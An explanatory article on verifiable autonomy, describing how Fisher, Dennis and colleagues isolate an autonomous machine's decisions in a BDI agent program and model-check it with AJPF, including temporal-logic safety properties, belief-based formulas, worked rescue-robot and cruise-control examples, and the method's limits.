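# Verifiable autonomy: proving a machine's decisions correct by isolating them in a symbolic agent

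## What does it mean to give a machine's choices to a separate agent?

Verifiable autonomy is an approach to building vehicles, robots and spacecraft that decide for themselves what to do. Engineers put the machine's high-level choices into one small program, separate from the software that steers and senses, and then try to prove mathematically that this program chooses as they intended. Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and colleagues, most of them at the University of Liverpool, have developed the approach since about 2010.

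"Autonomous" here describes only systems that make their own decisions and act on them without direct human intervention, the definition Dennis and Fisher use in their 2023 textbook, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*. Their example is a legged robot walking in a straight line. If it takes smaller steps on ice and lifts its legs higher on sand, it is adapting to its surroundings through continuous feedback, which they would not call a decision. They would call it a decision if the robot could also turn aside to examine an object of interest. They admit that this distinction is often hard to draw.

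Many machines need to make constant small adjustments and occasionally choose between distinct courses of action. A machine that does both is a hybrid autonomous system.

### An aircraft, its autopilot and its decision-maker

An unmanned aircraft's autopilot can hold a path, keep the aircraft steady and plan a route around an obstacle. On a crewed flight, the pilot decides where to go, when to change the route and what to do in an emergency. In *Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of tutorial slides, Fisher and Dennis describe their design as giving these decisions to a program. Once the program has chosen a destination, the autopilot can get there without further decisions from it unless the destination changes, a part fails or something unexpected happens.

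Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, divide such a machine into three levels, each with its own kind of analysis. The top level is the agent, which handles planning, cooperation with other machines and interaction with people. For this level they prescribe formal verification, which is proof about what the program can choose. The middle level is continuous control, which covers the autopilot's feedback loops and any neural networks or similar machinery. Engineers analyse this level mathematically and test it in simulation. The bottom level is the hardware (propulsion, sensors and actuators), which engineers test in the real world.

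Proof suits the top level because the agent's inputs are simpler than the control system's. A control system works with quantities such as speed and pressure, which can take infinitely many values. The agent rarely needs the exact figure. Its decision may depend on whether a value has crossed some threshold, but the control level reports this, usually as a yes or no. A program that receives only such reports moves among separate, countable situations, and a computer may be able to check them all.

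Control engineers' standard tool for modelling a whole machine at once is the hybrid automaton, a diagram of states in which each state has its own equations for how quantities such as speed and position change over time, with rules for jumping between states. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) lists its drawbacks for a machine with complicated decisions to make. The values possible in one state depend on the state the machine came from, so an analyst cannot simply study the states that matter for a decision on their own. The checking tools perform poorly as the number of discrete states grows. A hybrid automaton is also only a model of the machine, so checking it does not check the code that will run on the machine.

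Analysts who stay with hybrid automata often make them manageable by treating each decision as an arbitrary choice among all its possible outcomes. This causes false alarms about states that the real decision-maker would have ruled out. Dennis and colleagues see their method as complementary, since it simplifies the physics and keeps the decisions in full detail.

The layers are older than this work. Until about 1985, most researchers organised a mobile robot as a pipeline, in which sensors fed a model of the world, a planner worked on the model and an executor carried out the plan. Gat recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) that planning was slow and the world could change before the plan was ready. Rodney Brooks's "subsumption" design of 1986 dropped plans and stacked simple behaviours so that one could override another. Robots of this type were fast, but there is no record that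 the most capable of them, a soda-can collector called Herbert, ever completed a full retrieval without a fault.

Around 1991, three groups arrived more or less independently at the same compromise. A *controller* runs fast feedback loops, a *deliberator* does slow planning, and a *sequencer* between them selects which feedback loop to run. The roboticist James Firby had sketched this arrangement in a 1989 thesis. One of Gat's rules for the controller also applies to the aircraft. The controller's routines may fail, but they should always detect the failure so that another part of the system can respond.

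These groups wanted a robot that could take on a new task without a rewrite of its control program. Fisher and Dennis also want an engineer to be able to read the reasons for the top layer's decisions, because they find that in many layered designs the reasons for a decision are very hard to discern.

### Beliefs, goals and plans

In computer science, an agent is any software that makes its own decisions, and a neural network can qualify. A *rational agent*, as Fisher, Dennis and Webster use the term, must also have explicit reasons for its choices and be able to give them when asked. Most languages for programming such agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff set out in the early 1990s. Beliefs are the agent's information, possibly incomplete or wrong, about itself and its surroundings. Desires are its long-term goals. Intentions are the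 goals it is actively pursuing.

The psychological terms name ordinary data. A belief is a statement in a list that the program can add or delete. An intention is a stack of steps still to be done, stored with the event that prompted them. A plan is a rule, written in advance by a programmer, for reaching a goal or responding to an event.

BDI is itself linked to the older robots through a system called PRS. Gat lists PRS among the languages suited to writing sequencers. In a 2010 paper on satellites, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues credit PRS with pioneering the BDI style of control they adopted.

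Dennis and her co-workers write most of their agents in a BDI language called Gwendolen. The plan below comes from a cruise control they wrote for a car that should drive at the speed limit and keep a safe distance from the car in front.

```
+! at_speed_limit [achieve] :
    { B can_accelerate }
    <- perf(accelerate), wait;
```

The top line is the *trigger*, the event that makes the plan relevant. The plus sign means that the agent has just added something, and the exclamation mark means that the addition is a goal, here to be at the speed limit. The label `[achieve]` means that the agent keeps the goal until it believes it has reached it. Gwendolen also has "perform" goals, which the agent drops as soon as it has gone through the steps, whether or not they worked.

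The middle line is the *guard*, a condition that must hold before the agent can use the plan. `B` stands for "believes", so the agent must believe that it can accelerate. A separate rule in the program supplies that belief whenever the agent believes the distance to the car in front is safe and does not believe the driver is pressing either pedal.

The last line is the *body*, the list of things to do. `perf(accelerate)` asks the software below the agent to accelerate the car, and `wait` pauses briefly. If the car is still below the limit afterwards, the goal remains and the agent looks for a plan again. A companion plan has the opposite guard, `~B can_accelerate`, where the tilde means "does not". Its body suspends the attempt until the agent has that belief.

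The agent does all this in a fixed cycle. It selects one of its intentions, finds the plans that fit it, chooses one of those plans, carries out the next step, and then collects any messages and new *percepts* (discrete items of information about the world). Every step on an intention's stack stays linked to the event that put it there, so an engineer who wants to know why the car accelerated can trace the action back to the goal of reaching the speed limit, and check the plan's guard for the belief that allowed it.

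### From sensor readings to beliefs

The cruise control's agent reasons with statements like "safe", but a car's sensors produce numbers. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a satellite whose control system works with facts such as "thruster fuel pressure is 65.3", while its agent needs statements such as "a thruster is broken". They put an *abstraction layer*, which some of their papers call the abstraction engine, between the control system and the agent.

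In the satellite's code, information about each thruster arrives as five numbers: the pressure in each of two incoming fuel lines, the pressure at the output, the current and the voltage. The abstraction layer compares the output pressure with a threshold. It reports nothing at 65.3, but if the pressure drops below 1, it adds the belief `broken(x)`, where `x` is the name of the thruster. The agent receives only this belief.

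The abstraction layer also translates the agent's instructions into commands for the hardware. If the broken thruster is still using the first of its two fuel lines, the agent issues a single instruction to change line. The layer turns this into settings for several valves, records which line is now in use and, after a pause, withdraws the belief that the thruster is broken. If the output pressure is still too low at the next reading, the belief returns.

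Everything the satellite's agent learns while running passes through this layer, except messages from other agents. This makes it easier to prove things about the agent, because the layer's code lists every percept that could arrive. But someone had to choose the threshold of 1. A proof about the agent starts from the belief `broken(x)`, so it can't show whether that threshold was well chosen or the pressure gauge was working.

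### Proof, and how the programme began

Verifying a system means checking it against its specification, usually by testing. Tests cover only the cases that someone thought to run. *Formal verification* uses mathematical methods to show that the system meets its specification in every case, or to find a run that violates it. The most relevant form here is *model checking*, in which a computer explores every possible run of a system to check whether a stated property holds.

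The Liverpool programme grew out of model checking and turned to vehicles later. In 2008 Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, at Durham and Liverpool, reported experiments with Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), a tool that checks the agent's actual code rather than a separate model of it. In *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs*, Dennis, Farwer and colleagues (2008) explained that the work was motivated by people's need to understand why software that makes its own decisions chose as it did. Gwendolen dates from the same period. Dennis and Farwer, in *Gwendolen*, presented it as a means of testing their toolkit, "not intended for use as an actual programming language".

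That changed with work on satellites. The space industry was moving from large satellites tightly controlled from the ground to teams of small ones that would have to manage more for themselves. In *Satellite Control Using Rational Agent Programming* (2010), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues worked on this problem with Nicholas Lincoln and Sandor Veres, engineers at the University of Southampton. The abstraction layer dates from this collaboration. The 2013 article by Fisher, Dennis and Webster then described the general method for a broad audience of computer scientists.

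Gwendolen had changed enough by 2017 to need a new formal definition, which Dennis (2017) published in *Gwendolen Semantics*. The software is still in use, and *The MCAPL Framework Manual 2024* (Dennis, 2024) documents the current release. In the manual, Dennis thanks a British research council for seven grants on subjects from agent model checking to space software and nuclear robotics. The 2023 textbook, from Cambridge University Press, collects this work and has chapters on satellites, unmanned aircraft and ethical decision-making.

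### Always and eventually

A model checker can only check a property written in a precise language. AJPF uses temporal logic, which treats time as a series of moments numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A statement such as "it is raining" can be true at one moment and false at the next. The two main symbols are □, which means "always" (at every moment from now on), and ◇, which means "eventually" (at some moment now or later).

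AJPF adds letters for the contents of the agent's program. `B` is for what it believes and `G` for its goals. `A` is for the action it has just taken. `I` is for its intentions, and has an exact meaning: the agent has the goal and has also selected a plan for it. Here is a property that Dennis and colleagues proved about the cruise control:

□ (A accelerate → B safe)

A *safety property* is a statement that something bad never happens. For example, the agent never accelerates without believing that the car is a safe distance from the one in front.

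Their example for ◇ concerns a robot that searches collapsed buildings for survivors:

B found_human → ◇ (B is_free ∨ I make_free)

If the robot believes it has found a trapped human, then eventually it either believes the human is free or intends to free them. This is a *liveness property*, a statement that something good eventually happens.

A single bad event is enough to refute a safety property, and the checker can present the run that led to it. No finite part of a run can refute a liveness property, because the required event may still happen later, so the checker has to look for a loop that the program could repeat forever without that event happening.

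Both formulas cover only what the agent believes, does and intends, not where the cars really are or whether anyone is under the rubble. Fisher and Dennis chose this limit deliberately.

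## Why prove things about choices and not about their effects?

The Liverpool proofs cover what the agent decides and leave what happens afterwards to other methods. Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend this limit in *Verifying autonomous systems*, and Dennis and colleagues give a more technical version of the same defence. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. No model of the real world is exact, so nobody can be certain what effect an action will have.
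2. The agent chooses among distinct options on the basis of discrete beliefs, so a computer can examine all of its choices.
3. People judge a human pilot by whether the pilot chose competently with the information available, and the agent is taking over the pilot's job.
4. Engineers should therefore prove that the agent never chooses what it believes to be unsafe, and study the effects of its choices separately.

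The inexactness of models doesn't settle much on its own, because engineers rely on inexact models all the time, and an inexact model of a braking car may be good enough. Dennis and colleagues object, more practically, that modelling a machine together with its surroundings puts the assumptions deep inside an executable model, where users, and sometimes the modellers themselves, may not notice them. It is then hard to extract the preconditions of a guarantee that an aircraft will avoid a collision. If the proof covers only the agent, any assumption about the world has to be written as a separate logical statement, which a critic can read and dispute.

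Proof is feasible because the choices are discrete. Engineers search the agent's program for every percept that can affect it, and the model checker tries all combinations of those percepts. The result holds whatever information arrives, so nobody has to predict how the world will behave. The drawback is that the number of combinations is very large.

The comparison with a pilot comes from aircraft certification. A safety case for a crewed aircraft usually assumes that the pilot, given the right information and controls, will try to keep the aircraft safe. Nobody proves this about the pilot, but engineers can check what an agent will try to do by inspecting its program. Fisher (2019) makes this point in the slides *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, under the heading "No Psychiatrists for Robots?" Luckcuck (2020), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, compares the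 proof to a driving test that could establish beforehand that a new driver will obey all the relevant laws. An autonomous car could also lose its "licence" if checks while it was running showed that it no longer met the requirements.

But pilots also have to work out what is going on. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a flight on which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot realised what had happened and landed safely. Most people would call that competence, and it was largely a matter of reaching the right belief. A hand-written agent could do the same only if a programmer had supplied a rule for that pattern of alerts.

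### Accidental and deliberate danger

A machine can do harm because its agent didn't know an action was dangerous, or because the agent had recorded the danger and went ahead anyway. Fisher, Dennis and Webster call the agent "innocent" if its beliefs were not accurate enough. They think the most important thing to prove is that the agent never knowingly takes the dangerous option. They suggest that the public may well see deliberate danger as worse, and that few safeguards would protect anyone from a "vindictive" robot.

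These words are too strong for these programs, because a hand-written agent has no spite. If it goes ahead despite a recorded danger, the likely cause is a programming mistake, such as a plan with a missing guard or two goals that interfere with each other.

The distinction is still useful to anyone investigating an accident. Suppose a car with the cruise control described earlier accelerates into the vehicle in front. If its agent believed `safe` at the time, the investigator should look at the radar or the threshold for calling a gap safe. If it did not, the mistake is in the agent's plans, and trying to prove the agent correct beforehand would have exposed it.

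### Testing the formula

A conventional safety proof aims to establish, for the whole system, that

□ ¬bad

where ¬ means "not". At every moment, nothing bad is happening. Dennis and colleagues put the agent's beliefs in between:

□ B ¬bad

The safety property to prove is that, at every moment, the agent believes that nothing bad is happening. Liveness is also restated in terms of belief, so "eventually something good happens" becomes "eventually the agent believes that something good happens".

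Their paper also paraphrases the safety formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but that sentence translates a different formula, □ ¬B bad, in which the "not" comes before the belief. If the agent ever has no opinion about whether something bad happens, the safety formula is false, but □ ¬B bad can still be true.

Suppose a car's abstraction layer can report that the gap ahead is safe or that it is too close, but the radar fails and the layer reports neither. "Bad" here means that the gap is too close.

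| What the agent believes about the gap | ¬B bad (doesn't believe it is bad) | B ¬bad (believes it is not bad) |
|---|---|---|
| It is too close | false | false |
| It is safe | true | true |
| Nothing | **true** | **false** |

An agent that must believe the gap is safe before it accelerates will not accelerate when its radar is dead. Under the weaker rule that it may accelerate unless it believes the gap is too close, it will accelerate, and a proof that it follows the rule will still hold.

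The stronger statement implies the weaker one as long as the agent's beliefs are consistent, but the weaker one doesn't imply the stronger. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, which defines another language for rational agents, makes this consistency an axiom.

AJPF's property language allows only a single plain fact after `B`, so engineers cannot write `B ¬bad`. They have to decide whether to write `¬B bad`, which means only that the agent lacks the belief, or to invent a positive fact such as `safe` and require the agent to believe it. The cruise control uses both approaches. Before it accelerates, its agent must believe that the distance is safe, but it only has to lack the belief that the driver is pressing a pedal. If the brake pedal's sensor failed silently, the agent could ask for acceleration while the driver was braking, and the proof about safe distances would still hold.

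The difference disappears under the *closed-world assumption*, which treats every fact that the agent cannot derive as false. A textbook section, *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, contrasts this with the open-world assumption, under which an agent can conclude nothing from a gap in its knowledge. In a closed world the last row of the table cannot occur, because an agent with no report of a hazard concludes that there is no hazard. Gwendolen programs often work this way. As Dennis defines the language, a guard `B x` holds when `x` follows from the agent's beliefs by the kind of inference used in the logic programming language Prolog, and `~B x` holds when it does not.

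The assumption makes the two formulas equivalent, but it can't make up for a missing report. It is reasonable for facts the program tracks, such as which fuel line a satellite is using, but risky for facts that only a sensor can detect.

In one example from Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a grid of squares for survivors. It concludes that the area is empty when it believes that each square on its list is empty. If the list had no squares, the robot would conclude this at once.

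Some logic languages have two kinds of negation, so a programmer can distinguish "there is no reason to believe the road is icy" from "the road is not icy". *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) traces the idea to 1991 work by Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz.

### From beliefs to choices

Taken literally, □ B ¬bad is also an undesirable requirement, because a well-informed agent ought to believe that something bad is happening when it is. Fisher, Dennis and Webster encounter this problem with a satellite that should stay on a set path. They can't prove that it always believes it is on the path, because things may knock it off, so they prove only that it will then intend to return.

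A rule about choices avoids the problem. They state it as follows, where φ (phi) is anything the agent might set out to achieve:

B (φ → ◇ bad) → ¬I φ

If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. This is the most exact statement of their idea, and it allows an agent to recognise danger. But it has the same gap as before. An agent with no belief at all about where φ leads is free to pursue it. A stricter rule would let the agent intend only what it believes to be safe:

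I φ → B (φ → □ ¬bad)

The cruise control's property, that the car accelerates only if the agent believes the distance is safe, is closer to the stricter rule. AJPF accepts only single facts after `B`, so it can't check either rule in its general form, and engineers have to write out particular cases.

Neither rule works well when every option is dangerous. An aircraft with a failing engine can't stop and wait, and an agent that refuses every dangerous option has in effect chosen to do nothing. In 2013 Fisher, Dennis and Webster listed this problem as future work. They wanted to prove that the agent never chooses a course it believes is *more likely* to end badly than the alternatives.

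In the 2019 slides, Fisher describes a version of this without probabilities. The agent ranks its concerns, for example human life above animals and animals above property. If it chooses a course that violates one concern, the proof shows that every other available course would have violated a concern at least as serious.

There is also a cheap way to satisfy a formula about beliefs. A program that starts out believing `safe` and never drops the belief will pass □ B safe, however badly it drives. So a second analysis has to accompany the proof, and *Verifying autonomous systems* ends by dividing the correctness of a machine into two matters:

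- whether the system makes only correct choices, given what it believes about its environment
- how accurate and reliable those beliefs are

The article deals only with whether choices are correct. It suggests that engineers may need more complex methods to assess whether beliefs are accurate, since this can involve continuous quantities and uncertainty.

### The rival: checking the whole machine

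The main alternative is to try to prove the original formula, □ ¬bad, for a hybrid automaton of the entire machine. Model checkers such as HyTech and PHAVer start with a range of possible values for quantities such as a car's speed and its distance from the next car. They then compute a region that contains every value the quantities could reach before the automaton jumps to another state. The values at the jump become the starting range for the next state, and the checker repeats the process until it has explored every state. If no region contains a collision, the model never has one.

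This method becomes unwieldy when decisions are complicated. HyTech works on *linear* hybrid automata, in which every condition must be a list of linear inequalities that all hold at once, such as "distance at least 20 and speed at most 30". A decision that involves "or" has to be modelled as a chain of jumps through extra states, all with the same physics. HyTech also tends to split each state further, into one for each region of values the machine could have on entering it.

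A decision that depends on ten yes-or-no facts has up to 1,024 cases. A checker for hybrid automata may have to work through the physics in each case. A checker for agent programs may have to examine just as many cases, but without computing any physics.

The equations in a linear hybrid automaton can limit how fast a speed changes, but they can't make that rate depend on the speed itself, so the automaton can't model air resistance exactly.

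PHAVer reduces the work by replacing one part of the system, such as the software controller, with a simpler stand-in that allows all the original behaviour and possibly more. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that this is substantially similar to their own approach, although they are less interested in verifying the whole system. KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, can handle richer formulas, but it needs highly skilled users, and complex decisions are cumbersome to write in its language.

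The agent approach can't prove anything about physical distances or times. With a hybrid automaton, an engineer can prove that the modelled car stops before it reaches the one in front, for every starting speed in some range. A proof about the agent can show only that it decides to brake when it believes it should. "Eventually" in AJPF's logic sets no deadline, so an agent that brakes a minute too late still satisfies the formula. An engineer worried about stopping distances needs the hybrid automaton or some other analysis of the car's motion. Checking the agent is more useful when the engineer is worried about a large set of rules for what to do and when.

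### Objections

An agent that satisfies all of these formulas can still kill someone. If its radar misses a stationary lorry, for example, it may believe that the road is clear and accelerate. Fisher, Dennis and Webster acknowledge that without a complete model of the environment, nobody can guarantee that a machine will always succeed, only that it will always try to.

In his slides, Fisher divides trustworthiness into "reliability", meaning that the robot works predictably, and "beneficiality", meaning that it is trying to help. He says formal verification can increase confidence in both, but especially in beneficiality. He claims certainty about the agent's decision-making, but for practical tests of the whole system he lists "more confidence?", with a question mark. That seems a fair summary of what the method can offer. A regulator can't use it to find out how often the car will hit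 something.

A critic might add that the proof covers the easy part. Once the agent has the belief `safe`, one line of code can make acceleration depend on it. The abstraction layer, perhaps with the help of a neural network, makes the hard judgement of whether the gap is safe. Dennis and colleagues describe suitable abstractions as the key to linking a control system with a reasoning system. Luckcuck concedes that the checks assume correct sensors, and suggests monitoring the running system as well. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, observe that BDI designs often leave implicit where the agent's beliefs come from.

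Fisher's slides suggest the maxim "never fully rely on any component that has not been formally verified". By that standard, the abstraction layer needs a proof too.

Defenders can reply that the split at least shows which judgement is unproved, and that some decisions are more than one line long. When Fisher and colleagues tried to verify their satellite's agent, failed proofs revealed several bugs caused by goals and plans interacting in ways nobody had noticed. The objection is therefore strongest where perception is hard and the decision is simple, as when a car has to notice a pedestrian, and much weaker for a satellite with good gauges and many interacting plans.

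The formulas also can mention only dangers that somebody has named. "Bad" stands for particular words in the agent's program. If no programmer thought of black ice, the agent has no beliefs about it, and the proof still succeeds. Farrell and colleagues point out that new kinds of object, such as new road furniture, appear over time.

Fisher makes a similar criticism of conventional certification in another set of slides, *Verifying autonomous systems*. Such certification often assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that will not change over the system's life. For uncertain environments, Fisher recommends verifying how and why the machine makes its decisions. That helps if the agent has general rules, such as slowing down when information is missing, but it doesn't give the agent a way to represent a specific hazard like black ice. The stricter rule about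 intentions offers some protection, because an agent that needs a positive belief in safety will hesitate when it meets something it can't classify. This works only if the abstraction layer withholds the belief `safe` in such cases.

Engineers may struggle even to get a list of the known dangers. In his 2019 slides, Fisher asks where requirements come from and answers "They don't!" A client may instead ask whether the robot is safe, usable, or nice.

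### How small, and how general?

Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Fisher for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*. A logical program with 200 rules may be easier to understand than a statistical network with 200 nodes, but Muehlhauser asked whether this would still hold with 100,000 of each. Fisher replied that high-level rules stay relatively transparent as their number grows, but that the proof methods "do not scale so well". The aim is therefore to keep the agent as small as possible, since verifying a very large one is likely to be infeasible. Fisher hoped that a symbolic language would reduce the 100,000 rules to 1,000, or even 100.

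Muehlhauser also asked about machines that approach human-like, fully general reasoning, perhaps several decades away. He wanted to know whether a logical specification could still serve as their top layer, or whether more flexible, probabilistic reasoning would have to replace it. Fisher thought the logical specification could stay, but expected it to change a good deal. The agent would probably become more complex and might combine different reasoning components. The team was also working towards proofs about probability and time. For example, Fisher wanted to prove that when a robot is asked something, there is at least an 80% probability that it will believe it has received the request and then intend to reply within 30 seconds. At the time, the team could verify agents or probabilities separately, but was still developing ways to verify them together.

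It is hard to see how the agent can stay small while it becomes more complex. Part of Fisher's answer is that separate, lower-level modules do the planning, and the agent only chooses among the plans they produce. This keeps the agent manageable, but a proof about the agent then doesn't show whether the modules produced a good plan. Fisher has long experience of the method, but the answer on generality is a forecast, and proofs about a satellite or a cruise control don't test it.

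*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) makes a similar separation for software agents built on generative AI. It lets generative models propose beliefs and draft plans, but requires the surrounding architecture to adopt, monitor and revise them according to explicit rules. The premise about pilots also has a modern counterpart in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), where correct behaviour means deciding sensibly given the agent's own information and abilities.

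*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a robot design that follows the recommendation closely but had not yet been built. A BDI agent makes the "executive" decisions, such as which waypoint a robot in a nuclear waste store should visit next, while machine learning handles only narrower functions such as classifying images. All of the system's information passes through the component that contains the agent, so that the robot can later explain to a worker or an inspector why it acted.

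The 2026 report by Farrell and colleagues, which grew out of a 2024 workshop that Fisher and Dennis attended, is more cautious. It presents BDI as one option among several, alongside behaviour trees and state machines. Farrell and colleagues consider symbolic methods often easier to verify and learned ones typically easier to scale. They advise engineers to ask first which questions formal methods are suited to answer, and they expect strong guarantees in some cases for selected components or decision-making layers. They also warn that clumsy constraints on a machine's choices may make it safe only by removing any meaningful autonomy.

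## How is an agent program checked?

The robot that searches collapsed buildings has a program short enough to follow from start to finish. Dennis and colleagues simplified it from RoboCup Rescue, a widely used test scenario for mobile robots. The robot moves around a grid of nine squares, three by three, looking for a trapped human. Its sensor detects the human only when both are in the same square. The robot has one goal, `leave`, which it keeps until it believes it can leave the area. These are the plans for that goal:

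```
+! leave : { ~B at(X1,Y1), B unchecked(X,Y) }
    <- +at(X,Y), move_to(X,Y);

+! leave : { B at(X,Y), ~B human(X,Y), ~B area_empty,
             B unchecked(X1,Y1) }
    <- +empty(X,Y), -at(X,Y), +at(X1,Y1), move_to(X1,Y1);

+! leave : { B at(X,Y), ~B human(X,Y), ~B area_empty,
             ~B unchecked(X1,Y1) }
    <- +empty(X,Y), -at(X,Y);

+! leave : { B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y) } <- +found;

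+! leave : { B area_empty } <- +leave;
```

The capital letters are variables, which the interpreter fills in from the agent's beliefs. In the body of a plan, a plus sign adds a belief and a minus sign removes one. The first plan starts the search. The second marks the current square as empty and sends the robot to an unchecked one, and the third marks the last square. The fourth records that the robot has found the human, and the fifth lets the robot leave an empty area. The belief `found` triggers another plan, which sends the human's position to a second robot that lifts rubble.

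Dennis and colleagues wanted to prove that the robot never gives up early:

□ (B can_leave → (B found ∨ B area_empty))

Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty.

### Running every case

The engineer first reads the program to find which beliefs can only come from outside the program. The plans add `at`, `empty` and `found`. Only `human` depends on the sensor, so the list of percepts has one entry. If the engineer supplied no percepts, AJPF would examine only the runs in which the robot sees nobody.

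Next, the engineer writes a small Java program to stand in for the world. Whenever the agent asks for percepts, this program chooses at random whether to report that a human is present.

AJPF then runs the agent in this artificial world. AJPF extends Java PathFinder, a special version of the software that executes Java programs. Java PathFinder can save a program's state at a choice, follow one option as far as it goes, and then return to try the other. AJPF therefore explores both outcomes of the random choice, while an ordinary run would explore only one.

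If the robot visited the squares in a fixed order and checked its sensor once in each, there would be ten possible runs. In nine it would see a human in one of the squares, and in the other it would never see one. In practice the interpreter polls the sensor regularly, so there are more runs. Some can be strange, with a human appearing and vanishing while the robot stays where it is.

The random world is therefore an *over-approximation*, a simplified model that allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more. If the list of percepts is complete, a property that holds in every run of the model also holds in every real run. But a failure may be a false alarm, because the run that breaks the property may be impossible in reality.

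To check a run, AJPF converts the property into an automaton, a small machine that recognises runs that violate the property, and steps it alongside the agent. If AJPF finds a violation, it returns that run to the engineer as a counterexample. If it checks every possible run without finding one, it has proved the property.

Some runs never end. AJPF can still deal with them if the agent has only finitely many different states, since an endless run must then return to a state it has been in before. Dennis and colleagues also checked a liveness property, which shows why this matters:

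□ ¬B human → (◇ B at(0,0) ∧ ◇ B at(0,1) ∧ … ∧ ◇ B at(2,2))

If the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually have believed it was in each of the nine squares. If a programmer left `+empty(X,Y)` out of the second plan, the robot would leave each square without marking it and could go back and forth between two squares forever. AJPF would find this loop and return it as the counterexample. AJPF proved both properties automatically for the code as written.

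Having several agents adds another source of branching. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015), which applies AJPF to agents that reason about their roles in an organisation, describes a scheduler that keeps a list of the agents that are awake. It explains that at each step the model checker can try each of them as the next to act.

### What the letters look up

A formula in AJPF's property language uses logical and temporal symbols to combine checks on the agent's data. Each check applies to a single moment, and its letter specifies which part of the data to examine.

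| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| `B f` | `f` follows from the agent's beliefs, by the inference built into its programming language |
| `G f` | `f` is in the agent's set of goals |
| `I f` | `f` is in the set of goals and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| `A f` | the last action that changed the environment was `f`, and this agent took it |
| `P f` | `f` is a percept that holds in the simulated environment |

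Checking `B` can involve some reasoning. For example, no plan adds `area_empty`, so the agent derives it from its beliefs about the squares. To check `G`, AJPF only looks in a list. `A` stays true until another action changes the environment, so a rule about an action may have to hold for some time after the agent takes it.

The language has no variables, so the property about visiting the grid needs nine separate parts, and would need a hundred on a ten-by-ten grid.

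### Getting from beliefs to a rescue

So far, AJPF has proved only that the robot searches properly by its own account. Dennis and colleagues reach a conclusion about the world by adding three assumptions:

- The robot believes it sees a human whenever the two share a square, and never otherwise.
- The robot believes it is in a square if, and only if, it really is there.
- The human stays in one square of the grid.

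They then prove that the robot will eventually find the human, meaning that the two are in the same square and the robot believes it sees the human. Suppose the robot never believes it sees anyone. By the property about visiting the grid, it must at some moment believe it is in the human's square. Its movement is correct, so it is really there, and the human hasn't moved. Its sensor is correct, so it believes it sees the human, which contradicts the supposition. The robot must therefore believe at some point that it sees the human, and since its sensor is correct, the human is there.

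This step needs no further exploration of the program. A person can do it by hand, and Dennis and colleagues also automated it for the three-by-three grid using an online theorem prover, the Logics Workbench.

The proof fails if the human can move. The robot might check the first square, mark it as empty and go to the second just as the human crawls from the second into the first. It will never check the first square again, so after seven more squares it will believe that the area is empty, and leave. The property that it never gives up early still holds, because the robot believes the area is empty.

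The assumption about movement also requires the robot to move instantly, because only then can its belief about its position be correct at every moment. In the program, `+at(X,Y)` comes before `move_to(X,Y)`, so the robot records that it has arrived before its motors start. For a real robot, the engineer would have to weaken the assumption or change the plan so that the robot adds the belief only after a report of arrival.

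The rubble-lifting robot requires a different kind of assumption. In one version of its program, it keeps lifting until its sensors show that the human is clear. Nobody can prove that it will eventually believe the human is free, because that might never happen. AJPF proved that if the robot believes there is a human at some position, it will eventually intend to free them or believe that they are already free. Dennis and colleagues then assumed that whenever the robot intends to free the human, it will eventually believe the rubble is clear. Under this assumption, a message from the searching robot will eventually lead the lifter to believe the human is free.

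### Why the checking is slow

The searching robot has one yes-or-no percept. An agent with *n* such percepts can receive any of 2ⁿ combinations each time it looks, so *k* looks give 2ⁿᵏ possible sequences. For ten percepts and three looks, this is more than a billion. Researchers call this growth the *state explosion*. AJPF reduces the work by abandoning a branch that reaches a state already explored, but this helps less if the agent remembers what it has seen, because different histories then lead to different states.

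Engineers can also exclude combinations they think are impossible. This makes the check faster, but the result then depends on another assumption about the world.

AJPF is also slow at each state. A Gwendolen program runs on an interpreter written in Java, and during a check that interpreter runs on Java PathFinder, which has to keep track of the points it may need to return to. A single decision by the agent can therefore take a great many low-level steps. The benefit is that AJPF checks the program that will control the robot. As Luckcuck and colleagues point out, this doesn't slow the agent down, because the check happens before the robot is in use.

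Dennis and colleagues accept that checking a program directly usually takes much longer than checking a separate model of it. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (2024), which reviews earlier work before presenting its own method, describes AJPF as particularly slow.

One remedy is to translate the agent program into the input language of a faster checker instead of running it. The earliest significant work on model checking BDI programs translated a version of the language AgentSpeak into the language of SPIN, a general-purpose model checker, though *Model Checking of vGOAL* finds that process inefficient too. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) describes a translator to PRISM, a checker that can calculate probabilities. The translator creates one variable for each belief and each plan, and imitates the agent's reasoning cycle in two steps, updating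 the beliefs and then the plans. The translation takes tens of milliseconds on a laptop, not counting the check itself.

The weakness of this approach is that the translator may misrepresent the agent's reasoning cycle, in which case the checker proves properties of a different program from the one that will run. AJPF has a milder form of this problem when engineers use it for languages other than Gwendolen. They have to write a new interpreter with AJPF's toolkit, and *Model Checking of vGOAL* questions how faithful such interpreters are. General checkers for groups of agents, such as MCMAS, also need a model and were not designed specifically for BDI programs.

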